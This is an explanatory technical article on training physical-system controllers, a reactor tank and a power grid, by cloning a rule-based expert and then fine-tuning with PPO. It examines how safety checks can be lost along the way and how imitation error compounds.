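# Training a controller by imitating a rule-based expert and then fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning: how it is done, how safeguards are lost, and how to test for rare failures

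## What the two-stage method is and why it is used

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads measurements from a physical system and decides what to do next, such as opening a valve, turning a wheel or switching a power line. Many working controllers follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. A neural network can do the same job, and it is commonly trained in two stages. First, the network learns to copy the choices of an existing hand-written controller, called the rule-based expert. Then a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the network by trial and error to improve its score on a numerical measure of performance.

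Engineers call the copying stage behaviour cloning. It produces a network called the imitator, which PPO then changes into the fine-tuned controller. The handover is the switch from one kind of training to the other. The method needs most care in settings such as power grids, reactors and vehicles, where a single bad failure outweighs many small improvements. The rules in these settings usually contain safeguards, which are thresholds, checks and fallbacks meant to prevent a serious failure. The main worry about the method is that the controller may lose these safeguards during training.

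### A small example

A tank holds a chemical reaction that gives off heat, and its temperature must stay below 90 °C. Once a minute, the controller opens or closes a cooling valve. The hand-written rule opens the valve at 80 °C, closes it at 75 °C, and leaves it unchanged in between to avoid constant switching. Real building controllers have a similar gap, or dead band. For example, the rule-based baseline in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) reacts only when a room is more than half a degree outside its comfort range. The tank's rule also has one safeguard, which keeps the valve open at any temperature when the coolant pressure reads low, because a failing pump may not be able to make up the missed cooling later. In this example, low pressure occurs in one minute out of 10,000.

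*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains in detail the standard reinforcement learning terms for such a problem. The state $s$ is what the controller reads before it chooses an action. Here it consists of the temperature, the coolant pressure and the valve's current position, which is included because the dead band depends on it. The action $a$ is the choice, open or closed. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The hand-written rule is a policy that always gives one action probability 1. A network usually gives both actions some probability, such as 0.9 for open and 0.1 for closed, and during training the action is drawn at random with those probabilities.

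The reward is a number that the designer attaches to each step. In the tank, a minute with the valve closed earns 1, a minute with it open earns 0.8 because cooling costs energy, and crossing 90 °C earns −50 and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. The return adds up the rewards from some moment $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It matters for safety because a low value can make a large delayed penalty count for less than a small immediate saving. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of −50 that arrives twenty minutes after the next reward still counts as about −41. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it counts as about −6. If the delay is an hour, it counts as only about −0.09, which is smaller in size than the 0.2 reward for saving one minute of cooling.

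### Copying the expert

Behaviour cloning starts from a recording of $M$ pairs, each a state $s_j$ and the action $a_j$ that the expert took there. The expert is often a person, but as Santana notes, a scripted controller serves equally well. Training adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$, to make this loss small:

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$$

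The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the expert's action, averaged over the recording. A recorded pair adds about 0.1 to the sum if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. For continuous actions, such as a valve angle, the usual loss is the squared distance between the network's action and the expert's.

The same logarithm appears in the standard measure of how far two policies differ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given state, with $P$ and $Q$ the two policies' action probabilities,

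$$D_{\text{KL}}(P, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. If one policy opens the valve with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, the divergence from the first to the second is about 0.04. If the second policy's probability is 0.5 instead, the divergence is about 0.37. The order of the policies matters, so the divergence from the 0.5 policy to the 0.9 policy is different, at 0.51. When $P$ is a hand-written rule that puts all its probability on one action, the formula reduces to the cloning loss for that state, so behaviour cloning amounts to minimising the average KL divergence from the expert to the network over the recorded states.

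That average can be small even when the two policies differ sharply in rare states. Suppose a network agrees with the old policy except when coolant pressure is low, where it swaps the probabilities of two actions, 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 1.76 in those states but only 0.0002 averaged over all minutes. For comparison, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, reports a divergence of about 0.02 from a single update on a simulated hopping robot.

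### Improving the copy with PPO

PPO needs no expert. The current network runs the system, or a simulation of it, for a batch of steps. The algorithm then estimates which actions turned out well, makes those more probable, discards the batch and repeats the process with the updated network.

To judge how an action turned out, PPO trains a second network, the critic, whose output $V(s)$ is a prediction of the return from state $s$. The advantage is how much better the action did than the critic predicted. Its simplest estimate uses one step:

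$$\hat{A}_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic predicts 60 for the present state, the controller leaves the valve closed and receives a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 62 for the next state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the advantage is $1 + 61.4 - 60$, or about 2.4, so PPO will make keeping the valve closed more likely in that state. Most implementations add up such differences over several later steps with shrinking weights, so the estimate depends less on the critic and more on the rewards received. The critic's condition at the handover still matters because bad predictions produce bad advantages.

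PPO takes several optimisation steps on each batch, and without some restraint these can carry the policy far from the one that produced the data. The restraint works through the probability ratio, the new policy's probability for the action taken divided by the old policy's:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

PPO then maximises the average, over the batch, of

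$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

where "clip" means that any ratio outside the range counts as the nearest end of it, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If the old policy closed the valve half the time and closing had a positive advantage, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.6 and is flat beyond. If closing had a negative advantage, the objective stops rewarding further decreases at 0.4. The minimum matters when the policy has drifted the wrong way. Should updates for other states push a bad action's probability above 0.6, the clip does not apply and the objective still pulls the probability back down. The full algorithm adds a squared-error loss for the critic and often a small bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore.

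In 2017, Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. PPO scored 0.82 with the clip at $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.74 with the best KL penalty in place of the clip, and −0.39 with neither. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, still call PPO the default method of its type, but they cite experiments in which successive policies stayed close mainly because of other implementation details, not the clip. They also prove that the clip has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose strength varies from sample to sample, staying at zero for most and switching on abruptly at the edge of the clipping range.

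Clipping does little to ensure safety. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that "PPO clipping is not a safety filter" because it limits the incentive to change the policy, not the probability ratio or the KL divergence. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that clipping applies only to actions the controller took, so the probabilities of other actions can drift. Clipping also compares the new policy with the policy at the start of the current batch, not with the imitator, so changes can accumulate across updates. Ten updates that each stop at the lower edge of the clipping range would reduce the probability of a protective action from 0.9 to below 0.1.

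### Why start from rules

PPO can start from a network with random weights, which often works in computer games but mostly produces failures in a fragile system. Suppose three minutes in a row without cooling take the tank past 90 °C. A controller that decides whether to cool by tossing a coin each minute will reach that point after fourteen minutes on average, so hardly any episode lasts long enough to show what good control looks like over an eight-hour shift.

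On real equipment, the failures also cost money. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) found that exploration repeatedly damaged soldering-iron tips and cable tips, and used imitation alone. Starting from demonstrations can reduce such damage while still using reinforcement learning. In the block-picking trials of *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pretraining substantially cut the number of early resets on a real robot. The effect depends on the kind of pretraining, though, as a rival method in the same study did not benefit meaningfully from a more generic kind.

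Starting from a cloned expert also saves training time. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without pretraining on 15 simulated robot tasks. On the tasks where PPO from random weights reached the target score, cloning an expert first cut the steps needed by 69% on average, and pretraining the critic as well cut them by 86%. The experts were trained by reinforcement learning and stopped at 65% of the target score. A hand-written rule may be easier or harder to copy, so the percentages are a rough guide for the tank.

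A rule-based expert is also convenient because it usually exists already. Heating and cooling systems in buildings, for example, mostly run on rules, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An engineer can record such a controller for as long as necessary, and in a simulator can put it into any state and record what it does.

Speed is another reason to use the method when the expert simulates or optimises over many options before it acts. A network offers no speed advantage over a threshold rule, which answers instantly. In the nuclear-plant study *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026), the optimising controller that served as expert took about 348 seconds of computing time. A network that copies such an expert is often much faster and takes the same time for every decision, and the review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives this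 as a core motivation for the approach in practice. However, the network only reproduces the answers that the simulation gave in the recorded states. It doesn't run the simulation, so the running system loses any checking the expert did as part of it.

### Why not stop at the imitator

The cloning loss contains no reward. If the tank's rule opens the valve at 80 °C even when the reaction is nearly finished and the tank would have cooled by itself, a perfect imitator does the same, and its training does not penalize the wasted energy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, that imitation learning is not designed to outperform its expert, apart from some methods that add a mechanism for improvement. An imperfect copy is usually worse than the expert, because small errors lead it into states the expert never visited, where it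 makes larger errors.

PPO supplies the missing information. It trains the network in the states that the network itself reaches, and the network can learn, for example, that the valve can stay closed a minute longer on a cool day. PPO can also lower performance early in training. In two of the three tasks for which Kernbach and colleagues show learning curves, a cloned policy fell below the expert's level during the first 200,000 steps of PPO before it recovered.

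### History

*LeRobot* (2026), which describes a software library for robot learning, traces the first stage, behaviour cloning, to Dean Pomerleau's 1988 work on ALVINN, a system that steered a vehicle from camera images. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026), a study of power-plant scheduling, outlines how researchers later added methods such as DAgger, in which the expert supplies actions for states the learner has reached, and then began to use demonstrations as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The best-known early success was AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. PPO followed in 2017, and robotics groups combined it with cloning for tasks such as assembly. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*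 (2025) describes cloning followed by fine-tuning as a common pattern in language, vision and robotics.

### What neither objective contains

The tank's safeguard exists because a failing pump may not catch up later. The cloning loss doesn't include that reason. It measures only how well the imitator matches the expert's actions in the recorded states. If pressure is low in one recorded minute out of 10,000, an imitator that gives the protective action a probability of 0.01 in that minute adds less than 0.0005 to its average loss. It could offset this by raising its probability for the expert's action in ordinary minutes from 0.990 to 0.9905.

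PPO raises average return by learning from the states it visits. Lee describes its gradient estimates as local to those states and unreliable in states that were rare in the batch. A batch of 2,000 minutes will usually contain no low-pressure minutes, so most updates change the network's weights without evidence of how the changes affect the safeguard.

More data would not necessarily preserve the safeguard. Holding the valve open when the ordinary rule would close it reduces the reward by 0.2 a minute. A crossing incurs a penalty of 50 and ends the episode, which forfeits at most 100 of future reward at $\gamma = 0.99$. If each minute of holding the valve open has a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting a crossing, the precaution is worth at most 0.15 a minute, less than the 0.2 lost. Dropping the safeguard would then be an improvement under the reward as written, and PPO would be working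 correctly if it did so.

The designer can change this by raising the penalty. At a penalty of 500, the precaution is worth up to 0.6 a minute, which outweighs the reward it gives up. But PPO can learn this only from crossings during training, and a controller without the safeguard would cross the limit for this reason about once in ten million minutes. Kernbach and colleagues trained PPO for one million steps per task.

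## A worked case: a power-grid controller from rules to PPO

In 2020, the French grid operator RTE and its partners ran a contest called Learning to Run a Power Network. A team from Huawei took second place in one of its two tracks. They started with a set of rules, trained a neural network to imitate them, and then trained the network further with PPO. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues later rebuilt this controller, strengthened its rules and tested whether the network still did better than the rules alone (*Managing power grids through topology actions*, 2023).

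The controller comes from four programs, which the team named Teacher, Tutor, Junior and Senior. The Teacher lists useful actions, and the Tutor, the rule-based expert, picks from this list. The Junior imitates the Tutor, and the Senior is the fine-tuned controller.

### The task

The contest uses a simulated grid with 36 substations and 59 power lines. A controller must run it for a week, in five-minute steps, without a blackout. Each line has a thermal limit, and its load is its current as a percentage of that limit. A line that stays above 100% for three steps in a row disconnects automatically. Its power then shifts to other lines and may overload them, so one lost line can start a cascade. The run ends as soon as any consumer loses supply.

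The controller relieves overloaded lines mainly by switching connections inside substations. Each substation has two busbars, conductors that join the lines, generators and consumers connected there. Normally everything is on the first busbar. Moving some connections to the second splits the substation in two, which changes the routes power can take. This costs almost nothing, whereas power plants must be paid to change their output. Choosing an arrangement is difficult because there are so many. A substation with 17 connections has about 65,000 possible arrangements, and each further connection doubles that number. The contest grid allows 66,918 such actions, more than 97.9% of them at a single substation.

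The track also tested how controllers coped with sudden line failures. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' own account, describes an opponent program that cut one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. It had ten possible targets, and each line it cut stayed out for at least 50 minutes. The controller saw the whole state of the grid but got no warning of attacks. Before acting, it could use the simulator to predict an action's effect on the next step, but the prediction was inexact because it relied on forecasts.

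The score is the average over 24 test weeks. An immediate blackout earns −100, doing nothing earns 0, and completing a week earns 80. The remaining 20 points are for low energy losses, but no competitor won any of them.

### The list of actions and the rules

The Teacher runs through thousands of simulated scenarios and does nothing until some line's load passes a threshold (92.5% in the rebuilt version). It then simulates all 66,918 actions, takes the one with the lowest predicted load on the worst-loaded line, and records it. This search is far too slow for a controller in operation, but it only has to happen once. The team counted how often each action appeared in the record and kept 208 of the most frequent. Of these, 146 came from ordinary runs and 62 from runs in which a second Teacher deliberately cut important lines.

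Because actions are selected by frequency, one that solves a serious but rare problem may appear too seldom to make the list. Later training cannot restore it, because the network has outputs only for the listed actions. The second Teacher reduces this problem for line failures by making them common in the search. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, that a search that judges each action by its immediate effect can also miss actions that help only in combination with others.

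The Tutor follows three rules:

- While every line is below 90% load, it does nothing.
- Above 90%, it simulates actions from the list and takes the one with the lowest predicted maximum load.
- It reconnects any disconnected line as soon as the contest rules allow.

The Tutor simulates only one step ahead, so it cannot choose an action for its later benefits. It scored 44.69 on the contest's online test data.

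### The imitator and the fine-tuned controller

To train the Junior, the team recorded what the Tutor did in many grid states. Each state is described by 1,221 numbers, including line loads, power flows, switch positions and the time of day. The Junior's original network had four layers of 1,000 neurons and gave a probability for each of the 208 actions.

The Junior's first choice matched the Tutor's in about 37% of cases, and the Tutor's action was among the Junior's top 20 in 92%. Random guessing would achieve about 0.5% and 10%. AI4REALNET's *MORL Extension of PPO for L2RPN (Grid2Op)*, a later extension of the contest code that reuses the team's description, gives 30% and 90%. A mismatch is not always a serious error, since several actions may relieve the same line about equally well. In the contest, the Junior scored about 40, slightly less than the Tutor.

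The Senior started from the Junior's weights because the team expected random exploration to earn almost only negative rewards. PPO trained the network only on states in which some line was loaded above 90%. Between those states the controller did nothing, and training added the rewards from the idle steps to the reward for the preceding decision.

Van der Sar and colleagues give the reward for each step. If $u$ is the load on the worst-loaded line, written as a fraction of its limit, the reward is

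$$R = \begin{cases} 2 - u & \text{if } u < 0.95 \\ 2 - 2u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A step with a maximum load of 94% therefore earns 1.06, and one with 96% earns 0.08. The contest version added 500 for completing a week and subtracted 300 for a blackout. The rebuilt version dropped the bonus and cut the blackout penalty to 10. A step at 60% load earns 1.4, so this penalty equals the reward from about 35 minutes of normal operation. Most of the incentive to avoid a blackout comes from the reward that would be lost for the rest of the week. Neither version has a term for what would happen if a line failed, so PPO can learn about that only from failures during training, as in the tank example.

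The network is only part of the controller that runs the grid. Ordinary code determines when to run the network and reconnects lines without using it. After running the network, the code sorts the actions by probability and checks them in order until it finds a suitable one. Lehna and colleagues call the result a hybrid of rules and reinforcement learning. CurriculumAgent's *Agent Architecture*, the documentation of the rebuilt software, also defines the final agent as the Senior together with expert rules.

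The organisers report that PPO raised the contest score from about 40 for the imitator to nearly 50. They call the imitator a "reflex agent", which suggests that it acted without running a simulation first. If so, part of the gain may have come from the simulation in the final controller rather than from PPO.

### Stronger rules

Lehna and colleagues added two rules to the Tutor. The first is an N-1 check, which tests whether the grid would stay secure after the loss of any one component. Grid operators normally require this, but the contest's Tutor ignored it. Suppose one action lowers the maximum load to 85%, but the load would reach 120% if a certain line failed. Another action lowers it only to 89%, but no single failure would push it above 98%. With the N-1 check, the Tutor picks the second action instead of the first.

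The check works through every candidate action $a$ and every line $l$ on a chosen list. It simulates the action together with the loss of that line and notes the highest load anywhere on the grid. The worst of these results becomes the action's rating, and the check selects the action with the lowest rating:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \max_l \; \max_j \; \hat{u}_j(a, l)$$

Here $\hat{u}_j(a, l)$ is the predicted load on line $j$ after action $a$ and the loss of line $l$. The selected action is the best available, but it may still be unsafe because even the lowest rating may be above 100%. The check also takes a lot of computation, since a single decision with 508 actions and ten lines would require 5,080 simulations. Lehna and colleagues therefore had a Teacher run the search in advance. This search added 300 actions, bringing the list to 508, and the improved Tutor tries those 300 first.

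The second rule returns the grid to its original layout, on the assumption that the grid is most stable when every connection is on the first busbar. When the maximum load falls below 80%, the Tutor looks for substations it has changed. It simulates both changing them back and leaving them alone, and takes the better option.

### How the rules and the network compared

Each controller ran the 24 test weeks 30 times, each time with a different seed, the number that sets the simulator's random events.

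| Controller | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 |
| Older expert system | 26.45 | 4.52 |
| Original Tutor | 38.44 | 4.19 |
| Tutor with N-1 actions | 41.88 | 4.11 |
| Tutor with N-1 actions and return to original layout | 48.90 | 4.67 |
| Senior with N-1 actions and return to original layout | 49.12 | 4.08 |

The N-1 actions added 3.4 points to the Tutor's score, and the simpler rule of returning to the original layout added another 7.0. Both gains were statistically significant, but the Senior's 0.22-point lead over the improved Tutor was not (p = 0.85). The means and standard deviations in the table give a 95% confidence interval of about −2.0 to 2.5 points for that lead, so the PPO-trained Senior may be slightly better or slightly worse than the improved Tutor. The comparison did not include the rebuilt Junior, so it cannot show how much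 PPO improved on the imitator.

Neither controller was reliable. In 20 of the 24 weeks, at least one of the Senior's 30 runs ended in a blackout. Winter weeks were the hardest for every controller.

PPO's benefit had looked larger in the contest, where the Senior scored 52.42 and the Tutor 44.69. But the same Senior scored only 46.89 on the final leaderboard, a drop of 5.5 points compared with the supposed gain of 7.7. If the contest agents varied between seeds as much as the rebuilt ones did in the 30-seed results, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a gap of 7.7 could easily arise by chance. The contest also compared the Senior with a weaker set of rules. Lehna and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on having the right list of actions. A result from the contest's other track supports this, as a simple expert system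 that simulated 200 actions came second with 49.32, close behind the winner's 51.06.

The Senior's clear advantage was speed. The improved Tutor may have to simulate hundreds of actions before deciding, whereas the Senior ranks all 508 at once and simulates only until it finds a suitable one. Van der Sar and colleagues measured a more extreme case on a smaller grid, with 14 substations and no line attacks. A controller that simulated every action took about 370 milliseconds per decision, and a PPO network that chose without such a search took about 2 milliseconds. However, the slower controller completed every test episode, and the network completed 79%.

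The original Senior is missing from the table because it performed poorly on all 30 seeds under version 1.7.1 of the simulator, which is newer than the version used in the contest. Lehna and colleagues don't report its scores or explain why it did poorly. The original Tutor still scored 38.44 under version 1.7.1, possibly because it simulates its options in whatever version is running, while the Senior's weights reflect the version it was trained on. A software update can therefore justify testing a network again.

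### Where each safeguard ended up

The Tutor's safeguards did not all reach the final controller in the same way. The table describes the rebuilt version.

| Safeguard | What it does in the Tutor | Where it is in the final controller |
|---|---|---|
| Activation threshold | Prevents switching while all lines are below 90% | Code around the network, with the threshold raised to 95% in operation |
| Simulation before acting | Predicts the effect of each listed action and picks the best | Shaped the training labels, and remains as code that checks the network's proposals in order |
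| N-1 check | Favours actions that keep the grid stable if a line fails | Shaped the list of actions and the training labels, but the final controller does not run it |
| Line reconnection | Restores lost lines as soon as possible | Code around the network, which has no output for this action |
| Return to original layout | Undoes earlier switching when the maximum load is below 80% | Code around the network (absent from the contest version) |

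The N-1 check is the only one of the five that depends entirely on what the network learned. The network can choose from the 300 N-1 actions, but an action that protects against a line failure in one grid state may not do so in another. The check was meant to select the right action for the current state, and the final controller has no code that does this. Lehna and colleagues believe that the Senior learned similar behaviour, because both it and the improved Tutor spread their actions over more substations than the original Tutor did. This evidence is indirect, and they did not report how often the Senior's actions would have passed the N-1 check, so it is not known how much of this safeguard survived.

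The other four safeguards work however PPO changes the weights, and they account for much of the controller's performance. Lehna and colleagues attribute a large share of the score to reconnecting lines and simulating before acting. Van der Sar and colleagues show that changing the threshold alone can have a large effect. They trained PPO controllers on the 14-substation grid to act when a line passed 95%. The controllers survived 87% of the time steps when tested at that threshold, but the same networks survived only 19% at a threshold of 80% and 96% at a threshold of 99%. Line reconnection made little difference on this grid in normal operation but clearly helped when an opponent cut lines, so an evaluation without line failures would have made this safeguard look unnecessary.

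### Later agents

Most later grid controllers also combine a network with rules. Van der Sar and colleagues found PPO in 11 of the 26 solutions they compared, and hand-written rules in all of them. The contest organisers saw the same pattern in 2020, when every leading agent that used reinforcement learning also simulated its best proposals before choosing one.

The 2023 contest used a larger grid of 118 substations. According to the survey, the first- and second-placed agents were both built on the rebuilt pipeline. The survey places the agent from the software company Artelys second, but Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) describes it as the best on the leaderboard. Both agents added an optimiser that adjusts the output of power plants. The winner compiled its list of actions with three Teachers: one for ordinary overloads, one for attacks on lines and one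 for the N-1 check.

Agents without learning have also remained competitive. They took second and third place in the 2022 contest, and the second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning but got no better results. In 2021, second place went to an agent that simulated the Huawei team's 208 actions and chose the best one. It used a small network only to decide when to alert a human operator. Other recent agents stop after the imitation stage, including one from 2025 that learns from a rating of every action instead of a single correct answer.

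Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, replaced most of the simulation with a second network that predicts the maximum line load after each possible action. The controller considers only the 512 actions with the lowest predictions. On a 36-substation grid without line attacks, it earned 95% of the reward of a controller that simulated every action, and took 0.9 milliseconds per step instead of 184. On the 118-substation grid with attacks, it survived 435 steps on average, against 113 for ordinary PPO and 718 for a version of the 2023 contest winner limited to switching actions. These averages come from only five test weeks per grid. The design also moves a safeguard from the simulator into a network, which can make errors. The network's predictions cover only the next step and do not include an N-1 check.

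Other work gives the controller several goals. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) trains a set of policies with different priorities so that operators can choose among them. AI4REALNET's extension of the Huawei code adds optional reward terms for emissions, fairness and an approximation of N-1 security. The N-1 term could directly reward PPO for preserving the one safeguard that the final controller has no code for, but its weight is zero in the example settings.

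### Use by grid operators

There is no clear evidence that any operator lets an agent of this kind control a live grid, but operators do take part in the research. Lehna's co-authors include staff from RTE and the Dutch operator TenneT, and El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025) developed a method for real-world grids in a joint project between TenneT and the company enliteAI. Artelys describes a tool that computes day-ahead switching plans for operators but leaves the decision to people.

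The 2020 organisers also expected such agents to assist operators, not replace them. In one test week, the winning agent survived a severe attack with sequences of actions that human operators would struggle to work out. It then failed after another attack that the organisers thought a human could most probably have handled.

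## Recording the expert and training the imitator

Before training an imitator, an engineer must decide which states to record, which records to discard, what information to give the network and how to label the right action. These decisions determine how many rare conditions the training data contains, and whether the network can learn the expert's response to them.

### Which states to record

The simplest way to record an expert is to let it run the system normally. In the tank example, 10,000 minutes recorded this way would include about one minute of low coolant pressure. A simulator can also start episodes with the pressure already low. If a tenth of the recorded minutes come from such episodes, the network gets about 1,000 examples of the safeguard instead of one. Low pressure is then far more common in the data than in operation, but this does little harm as long as the network receives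 the pressure reading, which distinguishes low pressure from normal pressure.

The same approach works for line failures in a power grid, as de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova showed in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024). They recorded two rule-based experts on a simulated grid with 14 substations. The greedy expert chooses actions by the same rule as the original Tutor, and the N-1 expert adds an N-1 check. The N-1 expert supplied examples from the intact grid, and the greedy expert supplied examples from days when one of six lines was out of service. The researchers chose those six lines because the expert coped well without them. It failed almost every day when most of the low-voltage lines were out, and the training data contains no such outages.

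### How small errors compound

A recording of the expert lacks the states that the expert avoids, so an imitator's small errors can take it into states it was not trained on, where it can make larger errors.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator picks the wrong action in a fraction $e$ of the states the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the imitator passes through the same states as the expert would. The chance of at least one mistake in an episode is therefore at most $Te$. In the worst case, a mistake ruins the whole episode and adds a cost of $T$. With $J$ as the expected total cost of an episode,

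$$J(\text{imitator}) - J(\text{expert}) \le T \times Te = T^2 e$$

For a day of 288 five-minute steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is about 83 lost steps out of 288. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be 0.29 steps.

The loss reaches 83 steps only if all the mistakes fall on the first step of the day, which would ruin 29% of days from the start. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the day and each ruins the rest of it, the expected loss is about 38 steps. Both imitators match the expert in 99.9% of recorded states, so an engineer can't tell from that figure alone which one they have.

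### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, adds states that a plain recording lacks. Ross and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Record the expert running the system, and train a network on the recording.
2. Let the network run the system, and record what the expert would have done in each state it reaches.
3. Add these records to the earlier data, and retrain the network on everything.
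4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the version that does best in validation.

DAgger was tested on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Extra laps by the human expert did not help the imitator, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding about 1,000 examples, the imitator no longer fell off.

A rule-based expert suits DAgger because it can label states automatically. Labelling may still be slow if the expert runs many simulations. The N-1 expert of de Jong and colleagues averaged 4.7 seconds per decision on their small grid, so 100,000 labels would take more than five days on one processor.

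DAgger's guarantee depends on $u$, the most that one mistake can add to the cost of an episode if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To derive it, start with an episode that the expert controls throughout, then give the imitator the first step, the first two steps, and so on. Giving it step $t$ as well raises the expected cost only if it makes a mistake there. If that happens with probability $e_t$, the added cost is at most $u e_t$. Adding up all the steps gives

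$$J(\text{imitator}) - J(\text{expert}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\, e_t = uTe$$

where $e$ is now the average error rate in the states that the imitator itself reaches. If no mistake can cost more than five steps, the bound for the grid day falls from 83 steps to 1.4. But if a mistake can cause a blackout that lasts the rest of the day, $u$ can be as large as 288 and the bound is 83 again. DAgger teaches recovery, which is no use after an error that the expert itself could not recover from.

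In many systems, $u$ is large only in a few states. The tank can easily recover from a missed minute of cooling at normal pressure, but perhaps not when the pump is failing. DAgger won't make those states more common in the data, because the imitator's mistakes don't cause pump failures. The engineer still has to add pump failures to the simulation.

### When plain cloning is enough

The $T^2e$ bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead asked how the loss depends on the amount of data, and found that plain cloning often copes with long episodes better than the older bound suggests. For the logarithmic cloning loss introduced earlier, they proved that

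$$J_R(\text{expert}) - J_R(\text{imitator}) \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $R$ is the largest possible total reward in an episode, and $n$ is the number of recorded episodes. $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the network could represent, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If each step earns at most 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, rather than $T^2$ as in the older analysis. Keeping the same bound when episodes are twice as long therefore takes twice as many recorded episodes, instead of four times as many.

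The two bounds are consistent. The newer one bounds the chance that the imitator differs from the expert anywhere in an episode, and it depends on the number of recorded episodes, not their length. Longer episodes contain more examples, so the error rate per step falls as $T$ grows. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert's score did not grow noticeably with episode length.

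The result requires a deterministic expert, a network that can represent the expert's policy exactly, and the same network weights at every time step. Foster and colleagues show that, under these conditions, methods such as DAgger cannot improve on the bound in general. Most rule-based experts are deterministic and most controllers use the same weights throughout, but the network may be unable to represent the expert, for example because it lacks one of the expert's inputs. Some error then remains however much data the engineer collects, and the resulting loss in performance can again grow with $T^2$.

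Continuous actions are another exception. A network can copy an on-off decision exactly, but its steering angle will usually be slightly wrong. In a stable system, disturbances die out by themselves. Yet *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some stable systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on recordings makes errors in operation that exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. Plain cloning avoids this problem if the recorded states spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: collecting more varied data, and having the network output several actions at a time.

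Even a tight bound on average reward guarantees little about performance in rare conditions. If an imitator fails completely in a condition that occurs on one day in 5,000, it loses at most 0.02% of the possible reward on average. With 1,000 recorded days, the bound from Foster and colleagues allows a much larger loss.

### Idle steps and failed episodes

Many controllers do nothing most of the time. On the intact grid, the N-1 expert of de Jong and colleagues acted in 51,716 of about eight million steps, or 0.6%. A network trained on all of these steps could match the expert more than 99% of the time by never acting. The researchers therefore removed the idle steps from the data and let ordinary code activate the network when a line's load reached 97%. The resulting network has little evidence of when to leave the grid alone, so the controller depends on that code to activate the network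 only when needed.

They also discarded every day on which the expert failed, since its actions may have contributed to the failure. With one of the six lines out of service, this removed about 5% of the greedy expert's days. But the discarded days contain the states nearest to a blackout, as well as earlier decisions that may have been correct.

In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) discard less data but leave a similar gap in the training set. They record no label when no action can relieve the overload in the next step. The imitator may still encounter such a state, and its response will depend on how it generalises from easier ones.

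Another option is to keep these states and relabel them. A slower search might find an action that the expert missed. If no action can prevent the failure, the label can be one that limits the damage, such as an emergency shutdown.

### What the network receives as input

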